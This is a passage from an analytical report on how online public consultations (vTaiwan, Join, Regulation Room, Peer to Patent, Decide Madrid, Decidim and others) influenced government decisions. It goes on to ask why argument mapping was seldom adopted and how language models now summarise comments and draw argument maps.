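The agreement was less spontaneous than this account suggests. Moats and Tseng list ten sample statements that the moderator posted before voting opened. One was that Uber drivers should have insurance, and another was that taxi and Uber drivers should be able to work for different companies. At least two of the points that later united the groups therefore closely resemble statements the organisers had written, though participants were free to reject them.

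Moderators also removed about half of the statements as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. They deleted several long complaints that the transport ministry had ordered Uber to suspend operations and then failed to enforce the order. The deletions do not seem to have hidden a popular view, since a shorter statement that the government should suspend Uber and that citizens need not discuss the matter drew more disagreement than any other.

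The two camps were also less distinct than they appeared on the map. Its first axis captured 22% of the variation in people's votes and its second 6%, so the map left out most of the differences between participants. Moats and Tseng found many people in each camp who agreed with statements popular in the other. They suspect that showing users two separate groups may have hardened the division, and note that the split slightly preceded a turn towards statements plainly for or against Uber. That order is suggestive, but no study had tested how the display affects behaviour when Small and colleagues wrote their paper. The wording of the Uber prompt may also have contributed, since it could be answered yes or no, and Small and colleagues advise against narrow yes-or-no prompts.

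Both groups wanted fair regulation, but they disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough. Their agreement on principles also left the hardest question, what "fair" meant, still to be negotiated.

That happened in August 2015, at a two-hour public meeting that 1,875 people joined online. Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators, according to the news site Shareable. A large taxi company promised better service in exchange for prices that varied with demand. On 23 May 2016 the government pledged to ratify the points of consensus, and Tang dates the ratification to that August. Noveck and colleagues list four changes to the rules:

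- Taxis no longer had to be yellow.
- High-end taxis that customers book through an app could operate, as long as they did not undercut existing taxi fares.
- The apps had to show the car, the driver, the estimated fare and the customer rating.
- Each ride would be taxed.

Some of these resemble the moderator's sample statements in the earlier poll, which proposed that Uber pay local tax and that its cars be clearly marked. The ban on undercutting is harder to trace. MIT Technology Review does not quote it among the consensus statements, and one participant had praised Uber for saving the price of a meal. The ban protects taxi firms at passengers' expense, and it may have come out of the face-to-face talks, which the taxi firms attended but most passengers did not.

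The new rules did not settle whether Uber could stay. In November 2016 the company was still asking the president to let the public decide, as Toh (2016) reported in *Uber Says Taiwan Should Let the People Decide Whether It Can Stay*. In February 2017 the BBC ran an article headlined "Taiwan: The place Uber couldn't crack". Tang has since said that Uber operates legally in Taipei and that taxi companies have adopted its way of dispatching cars.

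The looser rules for taxis are the best evidence, by Vrydagh's test, that the consultation influenced the ministry. The ministry already wanted something close to the requirement that Uber's drivers get licences and register. Letting taxis change colour and compete through apps seems new, but confirming that would require knowing what the ministry had planned for taxis before the poll.

### Online alcohol sales

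The alcohol case moved faster but did not produce a law. Taiwan's finance ministry had decided around 2011 to legalise online sales. It held talks with alcohol merchants, e-commerce platforms and groups that feared children would find it easier to buy alcohol, but the talks had made no progress by late 2015.

In early March 2016 the question went to vTaiwan, where about 450 people proposed solutions and voted on them. Within weeks they had recommended limiting online alcohol sales to a handful of platforms and distributors, and having customers pay by credit card and collect their purchases from convenience stores, where a child would find it hard to pick up a bottle unnoticed. By late April the government had put these suggestions into a draft bill and sent it to parliament.

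Megill, who co-founded Polis, told MIT Technology Review that the deadlock "resolved itself almost immediately" once each side could engage with the other's ideas. Megill had an interest in saying so, but the speed is striking after more than four years of failed talks. The recommendations were also specific enough to write into law.

President Tsai Ing-wen's administration took office in 2016 and withdrew every bill awaiting approval, apparently to set its agenda apart from its predecessor's. The alcohol bill was among them, and as of 2018 it had not been reintroduced. The consultation had succeeded at every step its organisers controlled, and nobody had found fault with its recommendations.

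### The claim that 80% of cases led to action

By 2018 vTaiwan's organisers were saying that it had handled 26 cases, 80% of which had led to "decisive government action". An early version of the claim is in g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page*, a collaborative draft that dates the count to the end of February 2018. The draft describes three cases but does not list all 26 or define decisive action. Noveck and colleagues took their figure from a vTaiwan slide deck of the same year. The organisers therefore did the counting, and outsiders have no list to check it against.

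Eighty per cent of 26 is about 21 cases. Later accounts make the result sound more impressive. Noveck and colleagues also write that Taiwan used the process to formulate "26 pieces of national legislation", which counts every case as a law, including those that led to no action. Tang gave editorial help with that account. Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021) says that the government has "executed" over 80% of vTaiwan's proposals, but one case could contain many proposals, and a ministry might act on only a few.

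How often the consultations led to action depends heavily on what counts as action. Some cases ended in legislation. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, credits vTaiwan with a bill on closely held companies that parliament passed, and the law on financial technology experiments passed too. But a case could also end with a ministry explaining why it would not legislate, and the organisers do not say whether they counted that as action. The alcohol case could be classified either way, since the government acted decisively when it drafted the bill and again when it withdrew it.

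Many of the 21 cases might have led to action without vTaiwan. No case could start until a ministry agreed to be accountable for it, and some ministries brought drafts they were already proposing. Because ministries could choose the questions, they had less need to cherry-pick the answers. A fair test would compare these cases with similar drafts that the same ministries put through ordinary consultation in the same years. If 70% of those had also led to action, vTaiwan's rate would be about ten percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be chance with only 26 cases.

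### "A tiger without teeth"

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who had helped create vTaiwan. Jason Hsu, a former activist who became an opposition legislator, called it "a tiger without teeth" because the government did not have to heed the results. C.L. Kao, a co-founder of g0v, warned that ignored recommendations, like those on alcohol, could make the process look like "openwashing", a pretence of transparency. Karen Yu, a legislator from the ruling party, said that vTaiwan was not a high priority for the government and had at times come "close to death".

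The Tsai administration used it only for digital economy issues, because it thought the people who cared about these were the most comfortable with an online platform. Kao thought the government should have tried it on the bitter disputes over pensions and labour law. Those would have been a much harder test, because pension reform takes money from particular people, and the two sides may agree on a statement that leaves out who those people are.

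The volunteers tried to give vTaiwan more force through a digital communications bill, itself a product of vTaiwan. The bill would have created a legal framework for the government to respond to issues raised there. According to Noveck and colleagues, parliament did not pass it in 2019.

Activity has since fallen sharply. The organisers counted 26 cases in roughly the first three years. Almost six years later, in December 2023, vTaiwan's *Where do we go as a society?* (2023) put the total at "more than 28", still with an 80% success rate. By then vTaiwan called itself a "shadow government" and held weekly online meetings and occasional hackathons. Its main project that year was a consultation on AI for an OpenAI programme, not for a Taiwanese ministry.

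Volunteers had always run vTaiwan, which gave it a reputation for independence but also made it fragile. In *Civic Technology and Its Role in Digital Democracy*, a report for Taiwan's digital ministry, Liu and Chiang (2024) find that g0v's projects attract people who care about public issues but struggle to keep them without pay. They also find that the projects suffer when prominent contributors leave, and Tang, the most prominent, had left for the government.

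### Join and the participation officers

The government launched its own platform, Join, in February 2015. Join is best known for its petitions. If a petition gathers more than 5,000 signatures within 60 days, the responsible agency must reply within two months. The agency need not agree, but unlike with vTaiwan, it cannot decline to discuss the subject.

*The Missing Half of Open Government* (Berman, Lin and Griffin, 2025) reports that people filed 9,228 petitions on Join between 2015 and 2020, of which 210, or 2.3%, passed the threshold. By June 2022, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung, 13,853 had been filed and 289 had passed. Join therefore handles many more issues than vTaiwan ever did, and on a wider range of subjects, from hospitals to fishing. However, its users are not typical of the country. In a 2020 survey, 83% of active users were between 20 and 49, and 76% had at least a bachelor's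 degree.

Petitions lack vTaiwan's long discussions, but Join has sometimes used Polis to add some. More than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to cane people for drunk driving, sexual assault and child abuse. At first, some supported caning, some opposed it, and some thought it was too lenient. They eventually agreed on statements about preventing the crimes, and in 2018 officials were considering alcohol locks for cars and confiscating drunk drivers' vehicles. A petition that people could only sign or ignore would not have produced those ideas.

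Officials at first struggled to handle the petitions. Many concerned several ministries, and the staff who dealt with them kept changing. In November 2016 the premier approved Tang's proposal that every ministry appoint at least one participation officer, a civil servant who deals with petitioners and with colleagues in other ministries. The officers meet monthly and vote on which petitions deserve a workshop, usually choosing three or four. At each workshop, officials, the petitioner and other people affected by the issue look for a solution together.

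Berman and colleagues' main example is a petition that called the online tax-filing system "user-hostile". Officials, citizens and designers redesigned the system in a series of workshops and had a new version ready before the next tax year. Berman and colleagues report that it cut filing time from hours to minutes, but they do not say how anyone measured this. Lin, one of Berman's two co-authors, also co-founded the government unit that designed the officers' network. The finance ministry might have fixed the system eventually anyway. Still, users would notice the result, and the link between the complaint and the remedy is much easier to follow than in the Uber case.

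Software contributed little here. Berman and colleagues stress that the officers' network uses no new technology, only organised conversation. They also think it suits issues that are not heavily disputed, such as hiking permits or the tax system. In Rittel's terms these are fairly tame problems, because almost everyone wants a tax form that is easier to fill in. Join's record is good evidence that a government can learn to respond to citizens' complaints, but it provides little evidence about whether structured discussion can settle a conflict like the one over Uber.

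### What the laws achieved

Noveck and colleagues conclude from the Uber case that vTaiwan offers "a method for genuinely improving legislation". Their evidence is that the ministry adopted what the participants had agreed on. They do not report whether rides became safer or cheaper, whether more drivers had insurance, or what happened to taxi drivers' incomes. Neither do Small and colleagues, Moats and Tseng, or Bertelsmann Stiftung, and none of these main accounts of vTaiwan mentions any measurement of the new taxi rules' effects.

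Such a study would be difficult because the rules applied nationally, leaving no region under the old ones for comparison, and because Uber's legal troubles would have affected the market at the same time. Records of accidents, fares and insurance claims from before and after 2016 could still show whether anything had changed. Participants had named safety and insurance as their priorities, so a researcher would know what to look for.

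In July 2025, Berman and colleagues described a working network of participation officers involving 32 ministries. By contrast, as of 2026, the evidence for vTaiwan's influence on legislation still comes mainly from cases in its first three years.

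## Online consultations in rulemaking, patents, city government and lawmaking elsewhere

A Taiwanese ministry could keep an issue off vTaiwan by refusing to be accountable for it, but US federal agencies have less choice about consulting the public. An agency that proposes a regulation must publish its evidence, accept comments from anyone, usually for 60 to 90 days, and read them all. When it issues the final rule, it must also answer the criticisms in writing. Researchers can search those answers for signs that a comment changed something, which few other public consultations allow.

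### Regulation Room

Anyone may comment on a proposed rule, but large companies and trade associations have long dominated the process. In 2010 researchers at Cornell University opened a website, Regulation Room, for people who rarely commented on rules that would affect them, such as truck drivers, disabled air travellers and people who had struggled with a mortgage. In *Regulation Room* (2013), Farina, Epstein and colleagues describe the site's first five consultations, four for the US Department of Transportation and one for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

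| Proposed rule | Visitors | People who commented | Comments | Moderators' responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on texting by commercial drivers | 1,999 | 18 | 32 | 16 |
| Airline passengers' rights | 19,320 | 348 | 931 | 203 |
| Electronic records of driving hours | 8,885 | 68 | 235 | 111 |
| Accessible airline websites and check-in kiosks | 12,631 | 31 | 103 | 60 |
| Protections for mortgage borrowers | 12,665 | 144 | 236 | 109 |

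About one visitor in ninety commented. Only 18 people commented on the proposed texting ban, although any of more than 800,000 commercial vehicle operators could have lost their licence under it. The organisers blame the timing, according to *RegulationRoom* (Farina, Heidt and colleagues, 2012). The transportation secretary had announced a stopgap ban at a press conference six weeks before the actual rule opened for comment, and by the time it opened the press was covering other stories.

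Much of the organisers' work went into making the proposals readable. The airline proposal was nearly 25,000 words long, with another 34,000 on costs and benefits, all written at a graduate student's reading level. The Cornell team divided each proposal into six to ten short topics in plain language, with links to the original. Commenters had to attach each comment to a specific passage, which discouraged general complaints and sorted the comments by subject.

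The moderators were law students trained to run group discussions. They corrected misunderstandings, pointed people to the relevant part of the proposal, and asked for facts, examples and alternatives. When one commenter wrote that the trucking industry was already hurting and that shippers should be more accountable, a moderator asked how the rule could give shippers a bigger stake in compliance and whether the agency could lower the costs in other ways. In the first three consultations, someone replied to 60% to 70% of such prompts.

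The organisers deliberately left out voting. An agency has to justify a rule by evidence and argument, and a thousand messages reading only "I oppose this" don't help it do that. Polis would have been a poor fit because it collects agreement and disagreement without reasons.

### What the final rules took from the comments

Two of the five proposals had become final rules when Farina and colleagues wrote in 2013, and both rules cite Regulation Room. The Department of Transportation mentions Regulation Room commenters in its discussion of almost 20 sections of the airline rule. In one section, it credits them with influencing its decision to require clearer prices in fare advertisements, which airlines had opposed. But the department's proposal already covered fare advertising, so by Vrydagh's test, the comments probably only strengthened an existing plan.

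The mortgage rule offers a better example. The bureau had proposed letting borrowers report errors to their mortgage company by telephone instead of only in writing. Some consumers on Regulation Room objected, even though the change seemed to help them. They feared that a borrower would hang up believing the company had corrected the error, when nobody had made a record of the call. The bureau dropped the proposal, and Farina and colleagues report that it did so in response to these comments. Mortgage companies may also have opposed it for their own reasons, so the consumers' comments might not have been decisive. Still, the consumers raised an objection that the agency's lawyers could easily have missed.

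The most popular topic, peanuts on aircraft, did not influence the rule. The department had floated restricting them, without making a specific proposal, and people with allergies spread the word on Facebook. They and their opponents wrote as many comments on peanuts as there were on all the other airline topics combined, and cited dozens of scientific papers. Peanuts also dominated the more than 2,100 comments sent directly to the department, according to the Department of Transportation's *Enhancing Airline Passenger Protections* (2011). Peanuts do not appear in the rule's summary of its provisions.

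Some of the most useful comments contradicted the organisations that spoke for the commenters. National disability groups strongly supported the proposal for accessible check-in kiosks. Several disabled travellers were less sure, because they expected airlines to install the kiosks and then cut the staff who helped them through the airport. Farina and colleagues call this "situated knowledge", which people gain from living with the thing an agency wants to regulate.

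The researchers tried to measure the quality of comments and failed. Earlier researchers had scored comments for length, legal sophistication and suggested changes to the text. Newcomers' comments differed little on these measures, and a traveller's story about a kiosk would have scored low. In surveys, 77% of respondents said they understood other people's arguments better and 71% said they understood the agency's aims better, but only about 160 people answered. Officials told the researchers that the comments had taught them things they would probably not have learned otherwise, but were reluctant to give details in case someone used their remarks in a lawsuit against the rule.

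The department forecast that the airline rule would bring benefits worth $45.0 million over ten years, at a cost of $30.7 million. These figures cover the whole rule, so they do not measure the value of the comments.

### Peer to Patent

Patent examiners must decide whether an invention is new and not obvious, which is a more precise question than rule-writers face. One earlier document that describes the same thing can be enough to reject a claim. US examiners have about 20 hours for each application, and much relevant material, such as software manuals and conference talks, is hard to find in their databases.

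In June 2007 New York Law School and the US patent office launched Peer to Patent, a website designed by Beth Noveck, who later co-wrote the account of vTaiwan's four stages. The site posted each application, typically for 90 days. Anyone could upload earlier documents, explain their relevance, and comment or vote on what others had found. The site then sent the examiner up to ten of the best items, but the public had no say in the final decision.

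Patent examiners list the documents they rely on, so their use of the public's submissions can be counted. The Intellectual Property Office's *Peer To Patent* (2022) reports on the British pilot and gives figures for the American and Australian ones.

| Pilot | Applications | How the office chose them | What examiners did with submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2007–2009 | 223 | Applicants volunteered | Rejected at least one claim in 36 (16%) |
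| Australia, 2009–2010 | 31 | Applicants volunteered | Rejected at least one claim in 11 (35%) |
| United Kingdom, from 2011 | 172 | The office took those due for examination | Received submissions on 11 (6%) and found just over half useful |

These rates of uptake are high for public consultation. In eight of the eleven Australian cases, the public supplied decisive material that the examiner had not found independently.

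The British figure is probably closer to what a patent office could expect if it posted all its applications. In the United States, most of the first applications came from companies that helped pay for the project, and law students sought out experts to review each one. The British office took a cross-section of its computing applications. It also showed the public what its examiners had already found, which left less to discover. Even so, 11 applications received submissions, more than a thousand times the usual rate for that field, because outsiders normally almost never wrote in.

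Loiselle, Lynch and Sherrerd, students at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, evaluated the American pilot for the patent office. Their *Evaluation of the Peer to Patent Pilot Program* examined 125 applications, for which the public had submitted 438 items. Examiners used these submissions to reject claims in 26 of the applications (21%). Just over half of the items were not patents, and examiners find non-patent material the hardest to search for.

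However, only 10 of 102 examiners said that the office's own search tools could not have found some of the material. One said it would just have taken much longer to find. The public therefore helped mainly by saving examiners search time. Submissions with no explanation wasted examiners' time instead, as when one examiner received two computer manuals of more than 200 pages each, with no indication of which page mattered.

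### Whether the patent office made different decisions

An examiner who cites a public submission might have rejected the claim anyway on other grounds. In *The Unintended Consequences of Crowd-sourced Patent Examination*, Mitra-Kahn and Kim therefore compared 225 applications from the pilot with 580 others in the same technologies. Applicants had volunteered for the pilot, so their applications might have been unusual from the start. To account for this, the economists looked for something that made applicants more likely to join but had no bearing on whether the invention deserved a patent. They chose the delay between filing and publication, because the pilot offered a faster first decision and applicants who had already lost time had more reason to want one.

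They later published a different version, Kim and Mitra-Kahn's *The unintended consequences of crowdsourcing prior art search* (2020), which instead relied on American applicants being more aware of the pilot than foreign ones. Some of the results changed with the method:

| Effect of joining the pilot | Working paper | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the application | Slightly less likely | No significant effect |
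| Later patents citing the application | No significant effect | Substantially more |
| Requests to continue after a "final" rejection | More | More |
| Examiners' own searching | More | More |

The first two results deserve little weight because they depend on the method. The other two are more reliable, and they are awkward for a programme intended to make examiners' work easier. Applicants in the pilot prolonged their cases more often, perhaps because public review had given them confidence in their inventions, and examiners did more searching after their first decision.

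Lampe (2023), in *Crowdsourcing in patent examination*, compared 520 applications that went through Peer to Patent with more than 337,000 others from the same years and technologies. The estimated effect on the chance of a grant was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error runs from odds about 18% lower to about 21% higher. Among granted applications, those from the programme cited about 40% more non-patent material, though this count may include documents the applicants supplied.

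The submissions may have been useful even if they had little effect on how many patents were granted. An applicant can respond to a rejected claim by narrowing it, and then receive a patent that covers less. This benefits the public if it stops a company from monopolizing something others had already invented, but a count of grants does not measure that benefit.

Ho and Ouellette (2020) avoided the problem of volunteers by running a randomised experiment, reported in *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*. Over three years, 336 prominent scientists and engineers agreed to advise on patent applications, and the researchers edited their advice and submitted it to the patent office. The advice led examiners to search more, cite more scientific literature and grant fewer applications at the first decision. But the effects were much weaker, and the costs much higher, than advocates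 of peer review had predicted.

This is the best causal evidence among these cases that outside knowledge changes officials' decisions. However, it concerns invited experts rather than a crowd on a website. It also covers only the first decision, which is seldom final. Examiners approved only 11.4% of American applications filed from 1996 to 2005 at that stage, and most of the rest went on to further rounds. A lower grant rate is an improvement only if the rejected claims were bad. A more direct test of quality would be whether the patents that survived public review held up better when competitors challenged them in court.

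Loiselle and colleagues put the cost of running the website at $500,000 a year. At that rate, it would have cost about $1 million over the two years in which examiners rejected claims in 36 applications, or about $28,000 for each of those applications, before counting examiners' time. That is a small expense if it prevents a major lawsuit, but hard to justify if it only saves the examiner another hour of searching for the same document.

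The US patent office ended the programme in 2011. The GovLab's *Peer to Patent* credits the project with helping to change the law that year to make it easier for outsiders to submit evidence against a pending application. The GovLab grew out of the institute that ran the website, so it is not a neutral source. If it is right, the pilot's most lasting effect was helping to create a permanent legal way for outsiders to contribute, which few people had been able to do before.

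### Good input and no law in Finland and Iceland

Finland's off-road traffic law, in force since 1995, regulates where and how fast people may drive snowmobiles and all-terrain vehicles, and what landowners receive in return. The environment ministry's bill to reform the law expired in parliament in 2010 amid controversy. In the first half of 2013, the ministry and a parliamentary committee invited people to describe problems and propose solutions online.

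*Crowdsourced Deliberation* (Aitamurto and Landemore, 2016) reports on an exercise in which about 700 users contributed 500 ideas, 4,000 comments and 24,000 votes. Aitamurto and Landemore helped design and run the exercise, and interviewed 21 participants. They found that people gave reasons, answered each other and sometimes used stories as arguments, even though the website was set up mainly to collect ideas. The study had no comparison group, and its test was modest, since it required only that people exchange arguments and listen critically.

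In *Participants' Motivation Factors and Profile In Crowdsourced Law Reform*, Aitamurto and Landemore describe the participants as typically male, educated, in full-time work and strongly interested in off-road traffic, so they were not a cross-section of Finland. This matters less for gathering knowledge than it would in a vote, because a wilderness guide knows where snowmobiles damage the ground and a landowner knows who leaves the gates open. But people who stay out of the forest because of the noise may not join a discussion about snowmobiles.

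The reform was still unfinished in 2016. The public had helped with the research for a bill, but the ministry still had to draft it and parliament had to pass it. The research had also not resolved the conflict of interests between riders, landowners and conservationists that had stopped the earlier bill.

After Iceland's banking collapse of 2008, a council of 25 citizens drafted a new constitution in 2011, publishing 12 successive drafts online and inviting comments. The political scientist Alexander Hudson compared the public's proposals with the text and found that almost 10% of the proposals had led to a change, most often in the section on rights. In a referendum in October 2012, about two-thirds of voters supported using the draft as the basis for a new constitution. Parliament did not adopt the draft before the election of April 2013, and the parties that won had little enthusiasm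 for it.

The public therefore influenced the council, and the council's draft won a national vote, but neither the public nor the council had the power to change the constitution. Acceptance by one body is a poor guide to whether the next will accept a proposal. It also doesn't show whether the draft was good, because nobody can observe how a constitution works until a country has lived under it.

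### Citizen proposals in Madrid and Barcelona

In 2015, Madrid's council opened Decide Madrid, an online platform where any resident could post a proposal. If 1% of residents aged 16 or over, about 27,000 people, supported a proposal, the city would hold a public vote on it. Residents posted more than 20,000 proposals in the first few years, and two reached the threshold, one for a single ticket for all public transport and the other for a more sustainable city. Voters approved both in February 2017.

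The first proposal exceeded the city's authority because a regional body controls transport fares. The second was so broad that the council could count many existing policies towards it. Support was also spread thinly across thousands of proposals, and ten people with nearly the same idea might each start a separate petition. The Deliberatorium's moderators removed this kind of duplication by hand.

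In 2016 Barcelona used its platform, Decidim, to consult residents on the city's plan for the next four years. The council combined online proposals with hundreds of meetings, and residents could follow what happened to each suggestion. It received more than 10,000 proposals and accepted most of them. This figure isn't comparable with Madrid's two, because a proposal in Madrid needed a mass petition and a winning vote, while one in Barcelona only had to fit into a long plan. The council could accept a request for safer streets near schools, for example, without doing anything new if the plan already included a programme for them.

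Font and colleagues' study is still the best evidence that Spanish authorities favour cheap and convenient ideas, though it covered exercises older than either platform. Software doesn't remove the reasons for this preference, since councils still have limited budgets and their members still want to keep their own promises.

Public tracking could make cherry-picking easier to detect. Suppose residents submit 100 requests for pedestrian crossings and 100 requests to close a road to cars, and each set has the same average support. If the council accepts 80 crossings and 20 closures, popularity cannot explain the gap. Cost might explain it, as might the council's prior commitments, which a researcher could check in the ruling party's manifesto. To establish cherry-picking, the researcher would have to show that the council rejected affordable and popular proposals because it disliked them.

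### Bowling Green and California

American governments have recently tried consultations that follow Taiwan's example, using language models to summarise the results. In February and March 2025, Warren County in Kentucky asked residents in and around Bowling Green what they wanted the area to be like in 25 years. According to the organisers, 7,890 people took part through Polis, proposing nearly 4,000 ideas and casting more than a million votes, about 130 per person. A tool from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, then grouped and summarised the ideas.

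This is an impressive turnout for a county of roughly 140,000 people, and several times the number who voted in Taiwan's national poll on Uber. The organisers also reported at least 80% agreement on more than 2,000 of the ideas, but a resident could support a new hospital wing, better pavements and more restaurants without saying which should come first or who should pay. New York's wikisurvey made people choose between two ideas at a time, which would also have shown the county which ideas residents considered most important. The results feed into long-term planning, so it will be years before anyone can compare the county's spending with what residents asked for, and longer before the outcomes are visible.

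California launched its own platform, Engaged California, in the same month. The state had planned to begin with another subject, but first used the platform to ask people from the areas burned in the January 2025 Los Angeles wildfires what they needed to recover. It later asked state employees how to make government more efficient. The employees' suggestions seem more likely to be adopted, because employees know where their own office wastes time and their managers can often fix it. Much of what fire survivors wanted, such as quicker building permits, depended on the city and county as well as the state.

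### Faster sorting and better decisions

When a consultation draws many responses, officials can struggle to read them all. The British government's Consult, one of a set of AI tools called Humphrey for civil servants, uses a language model to identify themes in the responses and sort each response by theme. Officials check the themes and can change them. The Scottish government was the first to use Consult on a live consultation, sorting more than 2,000 responses about the regulation of cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. For a later review of the water industry, the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result.

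The government estimates that such tools could save about 75,000 days of work a year, worth £20 million. The saving is real if officials would otherwise have done the sorting by hand, but it doesn't measure whether ministers make better decisions. Evaluators compared Consult's sorting with that of human officials, so a perfect score would mean that the minister received the same summary sooner.

A summary by theme can also hide the most valuable response. In the mortgage consultation, the important point was that a telephone call leaves no record. A tool that counts themes might file it under "concerns about customer service", along with hundreds of complaints about waiting times. To find it, an official would have to read the individual answers or ask the tool for objections that few people raised. Decisions might improve if civil servants spend the time they save on that kind of reading,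 but if the department cuts their posts instead, the consultation will cost less without being any better.

AEI's *AI-Generated Regulations* (2025) describes an early attempt to use AI for more than sorting comments. Claude 3.5 was given the public comments on a proposed rule about airline fee refunds and asked to draft the final rule. It summarised the comments fairly well but often ignored the issues they raised or answered them without giving reasons. It also gave too much weight to how many commenters took a position and too little to the strength of their arguments, which pulled some of its recommendations towards the airlines. Today's models are several generations newer and may do much better, but this error is still worth testing for because it would favour whichever lobby sends the most letters. Regulation Room left out voting to avoid the same problem.

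### What the influential consultations had in common

The consultations that most clearly influenced decisions began with a narrow question, such as "Should borrowers be able to report errors by telephone?" or "Has anyone built this before?" A single person with the right fact could change the answer to either of these, but not to a broad question like "What should the county be like in 25 years?" Participants in the narrower consultations could also supply knowledge that the authority lacked or would have needed a long time to find.

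But Finland had both advantages and still had no law three years later. The table adds two other conditions: whether someone had to respond to the public, and whether that person or body could then act alone.

| Case | Narrow question | Someone had to respond | Could act alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage rule | Yes | Yes, in writing | Yes | The agency dropped a proposal |
| Peer to Patent | Yes | Yes, by ruling on the application | Yes | Examiners rejected claims in 16% of US applications |
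| Finnish traffic law | Fairly | No | No | Reform unfinished after three years |
| Icelandic constitution | No | No | No | The council changed its draft, but parliament did not adopt it |
| Madrid's petitions | No | Yes, above 27,000 supporters | In part | Voters approved two proposals |
| Bowling Green | No | No | In part | Ideas for a long-term plan |

Whether the body running the consultation can act alone seems to matter most. Where a second body had to agree, it could ignore both the public and the officials who had listened to them. vTaiwan's recommendations on alcohol sales were also dropped when a new government withdrew the bill. A duty to respond is weaker because the authority can still say no, but it does stop officials from silently ignoring a good point.

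Six cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions, especially since they tend to occur together. The comparison also favours consultations that leave a written record. US agencies and patent examiners must record their reasons, so researchers can see when a comment changed their minds. Comments might have changed Finnish officials' minds just as often without leaving any record. Even the most favourable conditions did not guarantee a large effect. The patent examiners in Ho and Ouellette's experiment had a narrow question, the power to decide and advice from hundreds of leading experts, but they changed their decisions less than the advocates of peer review had expected.

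## Why argument mapping was seldom adopted and whether language models change that

None of the consultations that most clearly changed a decision used an argument map. Regulation Room collected ordinary comments, Peer to Patent collected documents, and vTaiwan relied on votes and public meetings. Price does not explain why public bodies have used mapping software so little, because it has been free for more than twenty years.

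### Many downloads, few officials

The Open University reported more than 100,000 downloads of Compendium after 2003, but the software's user community had 1,867 members in July 2013. Of the 170 or so endorsements in its user survey, 32% came from people using the software for themselves, 27% from education, 17% from business and 14% from non-profit organisations. 1%, or about two endorsements, came from government.

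These figures are a rough guide, because many people download free software and never open it again, and a civil servant may need permission to endorse a product. Officials can also use maps without touching the software, as the Stirling planners did when they hired a consultancy. Even so, two endorsements is very few for a notation that Kunz and Rittel designed with government in mind.

### Four explanations

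One explanation is the cost of skilled labour. Someone who maps a live meeting has to decide whether each remark is a question, an idea or an argument, and place it before the conversation moves on. Few people can do this, and CogNexus, Conklin's firm, said it had trained just over 80 people in IBIS mapping since 2008. During the Italian party's online discussion, the map took 14 times as much of the moderators' time as the forum. But Southern California Edison valued its maps enough to hire a developer, and a government that valued them as much could afford a facilitator.

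Contributing to a map also takes effort. Anastasiou and De Liddo (2023) write in *BCause* that mapping tools "struggled to spread" mainly because they were hard to use and left too little room for natural conversation. Both work at the Open University, so they know the problem well, but they were also introducing a replacement, which gave them a reason to find fault with the older tools.

Intelligence agencies offer stronger evidence that effort limits adoption. They encourage analysts to use structured techniques, but many of these take so much time that they are "not widely used", according to a government research announcement reprinted by the security news site HSToday. Effort could also explain the lower activity on the Italian map and the popularity of Polis, where users respond with one click at a time. The dropouts from the CREATE test are weaker evidence, because people using ordinary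 office programs left too.

Anastasiou and De Liddo tried to keep the structure while restoring the conversation. They paid 216 people to discuss a topic in groups of 18, using one of four designs. The first resembled WhatsApp, and the second sorted posts into positions and arguments. The third added prompts to reflect on each position, and the fourth also had a reply button. They report that structure and reflection made discussion more cohesive and less polarised than the WhatsApp-like design did. But each person had to contribute at least twice to complete the task, so the experiment can't show whether unpaid residents would contribute.

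A third explanation is that the people who do the mapping gain little from it. A resident who splits a comment into an idea and an argument mainly saves time for the official who reads it. If this matters, mapping should survive where the same people draw and read the maps. In a survey about free software, personal users were indeed the largest group of endorsers, and one, who has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, wrote that mapping "helps me to slow down". However, such a survey would probably attract many individual users anyway. Edison's staff also drew maps that their own company would consult later.

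Finally, officials may prefer to keep their reasons vague. Two parties in a coalition can support a 20 mph limit for incompatible reasons, and a map would make the disagreement visible. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin and indirect. US officials did avoid telling Regulation Room's researchers exactly what they had learned from comments, for fear of lawsuits. But the intelligence agencies' own standards require analysts to explain uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and argue logically, and analysts still seldom use the structured techniques. A preference for vagueness therefore cannot be the main obstacle in those agencies.

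### How a language model draws a map

Language models can read ordinary prose, so contributors no longer have to fit their remarks to a notation. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that maps arguments extracted from documents, and *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes one that maps a model's own explanation of an answer.

Suppose a councillor writes: "We should put up 20 mph signs. Collisions fell after the neighbouring town put them up, though some drivers will ignore them." Combining the two methods, a model would work roughly as follows:

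1. Split the text into single statements: the proposal, the fall in collisions, and the drivers who will ignore the signs.
2. Give each statement a role. In the scheme GroundWork uses, which comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, the proposal is a claim, the fall in collisions is the grounds for it, and the remark about drivers is a rebuttal.
3. Supply the missing step, which Toulmin called a warrant. Here it is that the signs caused the fall and would do the same in this town. GroundWork marks such a step as inferred if no source states it.
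4. Link the statements with lines that mean "supports" or "opposes".
5. Shorten each statement to a few words, and keep the full text for readers who want it.

Shortening a claim risks changing its meaning. "Collisions fell after the town put up signs" could become "signs reduced collisions", which turns a statement about the order of events into a claim about cause.

Wang and colleagues checked 180 maps that GPT-5.4 had drawn for logic and visual puzzles. For 60 of them, they had told the model to justify a wrong answer. Two coders found structural faults in only five maps, and no labels inconsistent with the full text. The reasoning was much less reliable. Of the 60 maps for wrong answers, 43% contained false or invented evidence, 50% drew a wrong conclusion from valid evidence, and 17% left out a critical fact. Of the 120 maps for correct answers, 13% had unnecessary steps and 8% contained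 claims that nobody could verify from the puzzle.

Almost all the maps were well formed, including those that defended wrong answers, so a well-formed map doesn't show that its argument is sound. Wang and colleagues had also refined their instructions to the model before this count. Errors may be more common in maps of council minutes, where facts are stated less clearly than in a puzzle.

### Reading a map

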